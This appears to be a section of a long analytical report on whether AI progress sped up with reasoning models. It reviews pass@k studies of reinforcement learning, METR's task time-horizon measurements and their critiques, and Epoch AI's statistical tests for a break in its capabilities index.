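A hypothetical example shows how the opposite can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average score for one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 35 attempts at each problem, the base model does slightly better than the trained model, and with 256 it almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

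Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. During one training run, the score for a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

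Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard but solvable questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing rarely works because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

Another part of their evidence is weaker. They measured how predictable each token of the trained model's answers was to the base model, and concluded from the high average that the base model would probably have produced those answers. They analysed only two problems, and an average can hide a few decisive tokens. If a 2,000-token solution contains ten tokens that the base model gives a 1% chance each, those ten change the average by about 2% but reduce the chance of producing the whole solution by a factor of $10^{20}$.

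Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every $k$ they tried. So a small model can gain new ability after pretraining, but in their experiments it did so only by learning from a stronger model. They left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could also add new ability. Liu and colleagues argue in ProRL (2025) that it can. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL's results as mixed, with lasting expansion of ability on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks and plateaus on others.

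Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If even one is correct, the model's chance of solving that problem in a single attempt is around one in eight, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving other problems. In their run, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

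They then looked at problems the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model could no longer solve a larger number of others. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is less open to this objection. They trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, using a version of the algorithm that penalizes wrong answers even when all are wrong. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. They used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

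Cai and colleagues got past the dead zone in three rounds of training. In each round, they showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by half a point. This fits the distillation result, because a teacher again supplied the new ideas. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains without a teacher. Reinforcement learning applied directly to an unfinished pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only concentrated its answers.

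Results from late 2026 are still mixed. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to tasks that require tools and many steps, where one might expect pretraining to have taught much less. The researchers gave the base models a simple harness. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a base model with 31 billion parameters solved more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for its post-trained version. Post-training had raised the share of tasks that the model solved every time from 0% to 26%, and the share that it never solved from 12% to 44%. By the researchers' measure, post-training reduced the benefit of repeated attempts in 36 of 42 cases. They switched off extended thinking in the main comparison, and the developers had not fully disclosed how they trained the models, so the result applies more to post-training in general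 than to reasoning training.

Two papers from November 2026 add evidence on both sides. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* finds that training changed which answers models produced but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that hard problems contribute only modestly to the overall score but do the most to expand what a model can solve. It also offers an explanation for ProRL's finding that long training helps most where the pretrained model starts out weak.

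On balance, this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has rather than creating new ones, at least in standard training of small and medium-sized models. It does not rule out new abilities, since several training recipes have raised pass@k at large $k$. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek give a similar account of their own model. They write that the pretrained model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The question remains open for the largest commercial models, because outsiders can't run the comparison without the base models.

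Whether this step was a jump or a lasting increase in the pace of progress depends partly on this dispute. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that if training only concentrates the model's answers, the gains must eventually level off at a limit set by pretraining. Each base model would then get a jump, but progress would not stay faster. That limit may be far away, however. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models still scored over 40 points lower on one attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts. Developers could therefore keep improving their models for some time even if the training created no new abilities.

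For most users, the distinction matters less. A model that gets one answer in 256 right is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Raising the success rate from one attempt in fifty to nine in ten can make a system useful, wherever the ability came from. The base model's wider coverage is valuable mainly when a program can check every attempt quickly, as in a search for a mathematical construction.

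### Large gains where answers can be checked

In DeepSeek-R1's training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had a narrow direct effect. The first round used these tasks and raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates whose answers people would prefer, only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The score on ArenaHard, another preference test, fell by almost four points. The last round also rewarded general helpfulness, and it raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6% but the AIME score by less than two points.

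OpenAI similarly found that human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, found that the new models scored only modestly on it despite their large gains in mathematics. Programs can test code, but DeepSeek saw little improvement in software engineering because the tests took so long to run that it hadn't yet applied much reinforcement learning there.

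Epoch AI looked for such gaps across its whole collection of benchmarks. Reasoning brought essentially no gain on about a tenth of them, including a test of creative writing and one of identifying where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five points. The share of ordinary work that improved could be much smaller than the share of benchmarks, because benchmark designers favour questions with short, checkable answers, which suit this training best.

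Some evidence suggests that reasoning training transfers to other subjects. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised training. It also reports that the learned reasoning helped much less with general questions than with questions whose answers can be checked. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training tasks and still fall back on a brittle one in a different domain.

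The case for treating reasoning models as a separate technical stage is therefore stronger than the case for ChatGPT. The training method was new at this scale, and the difference was immediately visible on standard tests. On Epoch AI's combined index, o1-preview scored 5.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. That is about a year of progress at the chat models' pace, although the uncertainty in o1-preview's score alone means the gap could be anywhere from two to nine points. The jump was much larger in mathematics and competitive programming, and small or absent in writing. Judging whether progress then continued at a faster pace requires looking at the models that came after o1-preview.

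## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

To tell whether progress sped up with reasoning models, we need a measure that covers several years before o1-preview as well as the time since. METR's 50% time horizon, which Mollick called "startlingly regular", covers models going back to 2019. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025).

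### Timing people and testing models

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a programmer 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script. Most of the others take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. One 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

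METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the longer tasks while being timed, and its own staff timed the shortest ones. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. When nobody succeeded at a task in a timed attempt, the researchers estimated its length.

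Each model then tried each task about eight times, using a simple harness that let it run commands. METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before. When $t = h$, the logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The formula closely resembles the one Epoch AI used for mathematics tests, but it uses human working time instead of a difficulty score estimated from the models' results.

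Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the logarithms are natural, those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 1, which simplifies the formula to $h/(h+t)$. The curve predicts that the model completes a five-minute task 92% of the time, a two-hour task 33% and an eight-hour task 11%.

A horizon of 59 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every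 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A doubling every seven months

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-3 could do some tasks that required writing only a few words, but failed every task longer than a minute. Chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had horizons of 5 to 30 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

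To find out what had improved, contractors read the models' attempts, and the researchers sorted a sample of failures by cause. In 12 of 31 failed attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32, which fits with reasoning training teaching models to notice mistakes and try something else. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with a quarter for GPT-4, possibly because the tasks it failed were harder.

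The paper also contained a hint of faster growth. Both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run line, and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. Kwa and colleagues considered this departure from the long-run trend hard to distinguish from noise. They had started with only two models from 2023, and wrote the tasks of 30 seconds or less partly to extend the trend back to GPT-2. The trend therefore depends on tasks that take seconds for the early models and minutes or hours for the later ones.

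### The faster rates in version 1.1

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the measurements. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then estimated new horizons for 14 models. A doubling time of $d$ days means that the horizon grows each year by a factor of

$$2^{365/d}$$

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
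|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

With the original tasks, the estimated doubling time for the whole period fell from 212 days to 196 because METR had measured more models. The 196-day figure averages the recent models with the older ones, so if the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, it must have doubled more slowly than every 196 days before then. This looks like the slope change described at the start, and it appears with both sets of tasks. But chance can more easily change the slope of a line fitted to fewer models over a shorter time.

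### One straight line or two

An independent analyst tested the bend by fitting METR's record-setting models in two ways, first with one straight line and then with two lines that meet at whatever date fits best. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend towards the data. The analyst therefore compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra flexibility. For fits of this kind it is

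$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line, and $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities. The lower value wins. One line has a height and a slope, so $k = 2$. Two joined lines have a second slope and a meeting date as well, so $k = 4$. With 17 models, the bent line has to reduce the squared distances by more than 28% to win.

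The bent line did fit better. The analyst then repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The bent line still fit better, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual models. However, BIC penalizes the bent line somewhat too little here, because searching through all possible dates for the bend gives the line more flexibility than one extra parameter suggests.

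The date of the bend was much less stable. In a distribution of best-fitting dates, the median was late April 2024 and the middle half ran from late February to early May, but the earliest 5% fell at the start of 2023 or before. Nearly all of these dates are several months before o1-preview, so taken literally, the bend began before reasoning models went on sale. Several chat models were also on the faster line. The analyst fitted one line to the reasoning models and another to the rest, and thought the difference was good evidence that reasoning caused the speed-up. But all the reasoning models are recent, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of release date. Epoch AI has compared a wider range of curves using the same data.

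### Why the bend is hard to date

In version 1.1, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the version that OpenAI released eight months later has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Epoch AI's index shows the same flat period after GPT-4. Because of this period, the growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. The horizon doubled every 148 days from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, which reached 214 minutes in August 2025. It doubled about every 83 days from GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, to GPT-5. The second rate is faster because it leaves out the flat year and covers only the recovery from it.

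The long trend also mixes two sets of measurements. METR didn't test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, partly because that would have required large changes to the harness, so it kept their old horizon estimates. The new tasks lowered the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These changes would bend a straight trend line, because they lower its middle and raise its right end while the left end stays the same. METR noticed that the combined trend was slightly less straight than the original.

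Even without the older models, changing the tasks reduced the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new figure is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

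The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Removing models at random can't reveal this unevenness, because every model faces the same tasks.

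GPT-4 was near the bottom of this easy stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in version 1.1, was above the top of it, so some of the rapid growth in 2024 could be an effect of the scale. The growth that followed could not, because it was on a part of the scale that Fithian found close to even. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, less than six months apart, the horizon doubled about every 89 days. A rate based on two models is uncertain, but this growth in 2025 is better evidence of a faster pace than the position of the bend in 2024 is.

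### How far the numbers can be trusted

The most obvious criticism is that the intervals are very wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and almost two years at the slowest.

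Kwa and colleagues respond that most of this error is common to all the models, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. This holds only if the error is proportionally the same for short and long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 104 days for similar models on their own tasks. They attribute the difference to annotators underestimating how long the easiest problems take, which made the older models look weaker than they were.

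ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the same argument by including the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts. One possible bias remains untested because the necessary data aren't public. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short, and growth would be faster than measured.

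A related criticism is that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, and estimated the rest. In a technical note from March 2026, METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. When METR counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%. A more speculative correction for noise lowered them by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%.

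The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available online reduced the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

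These corrections matter a lot for judging whether an AI can do a day's work. They matter less for the trend, because a 30% reduction in the newest horizon is only half a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the fastest rate. But most of them lower the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so recent growth may be slightly slower than the table suggests.

### Software tasks and ordinary work

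Critics also object that the tasks are mostly about software, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates fell by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But they rose over time at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. METR's later work also found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the length of task AI could complete varied greatly between them.

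The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. When METR timed people on problems from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between METR's results and ordinary work is enormous and growing. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results using the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

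Because these are extrapolations, the ratios include errors in converting one scale to another as well as any fault in METR's tasks. Differences in whose working time the companies used could also explain part of the gap. The difference in growth is a more serious challenge to METR because it conflicts with the finding that AI improves at a similar speed on messier tasks. But a few months of data from two companies aren't enough to show whether the faster trend is limited to tasks with checkable answers.

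### The 16-hour ceiling and the new tasks

METR can find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it has enough tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but METR can't detect a moderate jump using tasks that are nearly too easy for the model.

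METR published an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities have also become harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

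That rate is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, which falls between the version 1.1 figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The small difference from the earlier rates means little, because METR changed the tasks again. There is no sign of a return to doubling every seven months, which would be a much larger change. The faster pace has therefore lasted well beyond the first reasoning models, as one would expect if the trend became steeper rather than jumping once.

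Results on open-ended tasks are less clear. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The measured doubling times therefore apply mainly to work that a program can check.

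## Epoch AI's tests for a break in the trend

METR's measure consists mostly of software tasks, so the bend in its trend could be specific to that kind of work. Epoch AI looked for a bend in a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Its three analyses, published between December 2025 and September 2026, all found that progress was about twice as fast in the later period, but the date of the change and the size of any jump depend on the choice of fitted lines and models.

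### How the index puts many benchmarks on one scale

The ECI has to compare models that never took the same tests, because developers stop using a benchmark once models do too well on it. Epoch AI compares its solution to chess ratings, which can put players and chess puzzles on the same scale. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score $S$ follows the same S-shaped curve $\sigma$ that the group used to combine mathematics tests:

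$$S = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

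The formula can compare two models that have no test in common if a third model has taken both tests. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 73% on the easy one, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. A new model scores 27% on the hard one, which puts it 10 points below. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark (20 points above) and 12% on the hard one (20 points below), so the hard benchmark must be 40 points more difficult. The new model is therefore 30 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and 20 points better than the old model.

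Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses only the benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume steady growth. The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI says that the absolute numbers mean nothing on their own, but that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, each ECI point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on ARC-AGI by $e^{0.21}$, or about 1.23, whether the model is weak or strong. If real benchmarks don't follow this formula, part of the scale could be stretched, and progress there would look faster than it was. METR's time horizons may have a similar problem between 2 and 30 minutes.

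Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A single number for each model's overall ability predicted most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They accept that one number can't fully describe a model. Several Claude models, for instance, did better on programming problems than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images.

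### The bent line of December 2025

Ho and colleagues also tried to detect changes in the pace of progress. They fitted two joined lines to the frontier, with the bend at the date that best fit the data. That date was April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on the ECI's scale.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how often the method finds a speed-up that isn't there. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it reported a speed-up in 38% of the simulated histories that had none. If a speed-up and a steady trend were equally likely beforehand, and the method never missed a real speed-up, a positive result would make a speed-up only 72% likely ($1/1.38$). The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible changes and checking them against other evidence.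 In the real data, the pace increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold.

In December 2025, Epoch AI ran a similar search on frontier scores going back to December 2021. The best-fitting bend was again in April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The matching date is weak confirmation, because both searches used largely the same scores. The bent line had a better (lower) BIC than a single straight line, 47.0 against 50.4. Epoch AI then drew 2,000 random samples from the data, and the bent line did better in about 80% of them. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. As with the independent analysis of METR's data, BIC doesn't fully penalize searching through thousands of possible dates.

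Using the same method, Epoch found a smaller bend in METR's time horizons, an acceleration of 40%. It came in October 2024, six months after the bend in the ECI.

The scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain. The 90% interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with these scores but says its conclusions don't change substantially without them.

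The older scores also make GPT-4 look like less of a jump than the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Epoch AI gave 118.6 to the GPT-3.5 of March 2022 and 125.8 to GPT-4, released a year later. That rise of about 7 points in a year is close to the normal pace of the period. But the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, so a large jump is still possible.

This analysis could find a change of pace but not a jump, because the two lines had to meet. Epoch AI also hadn't compared the bent line with smooth curves that steepen continuously.

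### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, addressed both limits by comparing eight kinds of curve. Three were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five were smooth curves that steepen at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

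A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early models, forecast the scores of later ones, added the next model to the data and repeated the process. Its main measure was the error over the following six months,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is an actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 points give an RMSE of 2.4, although the average error is 2.

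Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. On the first three together, the pair of separate lines did best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of a speed-up.

The broad conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But several of the steepening curves did almost as well as the two lines on each measure. The test is therefore good evidence against a constant pace from 2023 onward, and weaker evidence that the pace changed suddenly. Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate.

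### The level jump of September 2024

The September 2026 analysis, which gave the rates of 14 and 6 points a year, used 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting chat models. It fitted a separate line to each group. Epoch AI published the height of both lines week by week, which makes it possible to calculate the jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the older line at about 132.6. The older line rises 6.4 points a year before rounding, so

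$$\text{jump} = 137.3 - 132.6 = 4.7 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{4.7}{6.4} = 0.73 \text{ years}$$

Reasoning models therefore started about nine months ahead of the older trend. In the interrupted time series equation, $\beta_2$ would be 4.7, and $\beta_3$, the difference between the two slopes, would be about 7.8.

The faster pace added another 4.7 points in just over seven months. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. Three quarters of that gap came from the faster pace and the rest from the jump.

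The lines are averages, so individual models score above or below them. The two models released that day scored 3.2 and 4.0 points above the older line. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting chat model was then about 127 to 138, so either score could have come from an unusually good chat model. The jump became clear only with later releases such as o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024, more than 8 points above the older line.

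Comparing related models from the same developer is another way to estimate the jump. Epoch AI's data include three convenient pairs:

| Chat model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |

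The average difference is 4.4 points, close to the gap between the lines. Three pairs with such varied results can't establish the size of the jump, but they suggest that it isn't just a product of how Epoch AI drew its lines.

The September data also help answer a question the April report left open, whether the pace changed suddenly or kept rising. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the pace had risen gradually from 6 points a year to 14, it would probably have kept rising. The nearly equal rates fit a change to a new, constant pace better, although they are based on three scores.

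### A bend five months before o1

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it is odd that the December 2025 analysis put the bend in April 2024, five months before anyone could use one. The requirement that the two lines meet may explain much of this. Suppose the frontier really did jump in September 2024 and then rose faster. A bent line can't reproduce the jump, so it has to start rising earlier to reach the higher scores in time. The two lines of the September 2026 analysis show how large this effect could be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the older one after

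$$\frac{4.7}{14.2 - 6.4} = 0.60 \text{ years}$$

or about seven months. They cross in early February 2024, two months before the bend that Epoch AI had found. An early bend is therefore what one would expect from this method if the real change came with o1.

But progress may also have picked up before o1. Chat models set three records between April and June 2024, within the 90% interval for the date of the bend (March 2023 to August 2024). That interval ends just before the release of o1-preview, but the estimate assumes that there was no jump. The choice between these explanations depends on how fast chat models were improving, which is the least certain part of the analysis.

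### How fast were chat models improving?

Epoch AI started its older line at GPT-4 because it considered GPT-4 the first genuine frontier model in the standard ECI data. This choice lowers the slope, because the line begins with the flat year after GPT-4. Straight lines fitted to other selections of the same scores show how much the choice matters. Every row uses Epoch AI's reasoning line, which rises 14.2 points a year.

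| Models on the older line | Points a year | Speed-up with reasoning models | Jump on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chat-model records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI's choice) | 6.4 | 2.2 times | 4.7 points |
| The same models without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 times | 4.9 points |
| Only the five records set before o1-preview | 2.3 | 6.2 times | 8.1 points |

Removing one model nearly eliminates the change of pace. But leaving it out is no fairer than Epoch AI's choice, because the line then starts at the end of the flat year, just as several companies were catching up. The last row has the opposite problem, since it includes the whole flat year and only the beginning of the recovery. The older data in the December 2025 analysis gave 8.3 points a year, a reasonable middle figure, though it depends on the uncertain scores from 2021 and 2022.

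All three selections show a jump and a faster pace. The jump is at least 4.7 points in each, but its equivalent in months ranges from five and a half months in the second row to three and a half years in the last, because the conversion divides by the old pace. The nine-month figure is therefore much less reliable than the 4.7-point figure.

Epoch AI also sorted the models by hand. It counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones that it named, and the rest as non-reasoning. This puts GPT-4.1, a chat model from April 2025, in the wrong group. The error doesn't affect the line, because GPT-4.1 set no record.

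A bigger difficulty is that half of the chat-model records came after o1-preview. By then, developers may have been putting more effort into reasoning models, which would slow progress in chat models. They could also train chat models on text written by reasoning models, which would speed up that progress. So the chat-model trend is an imperfect guide to how AI would have progressed without reasoning models.

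Unlike comparing early models with late ones, sorting by type makes it possible to compare models released at about the same time, because companies released record-setting models of both types for five and a half months. In the last week of February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that scored 141.8, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the best chat model yet, which scored 137.6. Release dates can't explain that difference, although the two companies' models also differed in other ways.

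### Three changes at once, and the WeirdML exception

Even a clear break at the first reasoning models wouldn't show which part of the new approach caused it. Epoch AI points out that three related changes came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning after pretraining, long chains of thought, and more inference compute. For this reason, it calls its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models "not a perfectly clean dichotomy".

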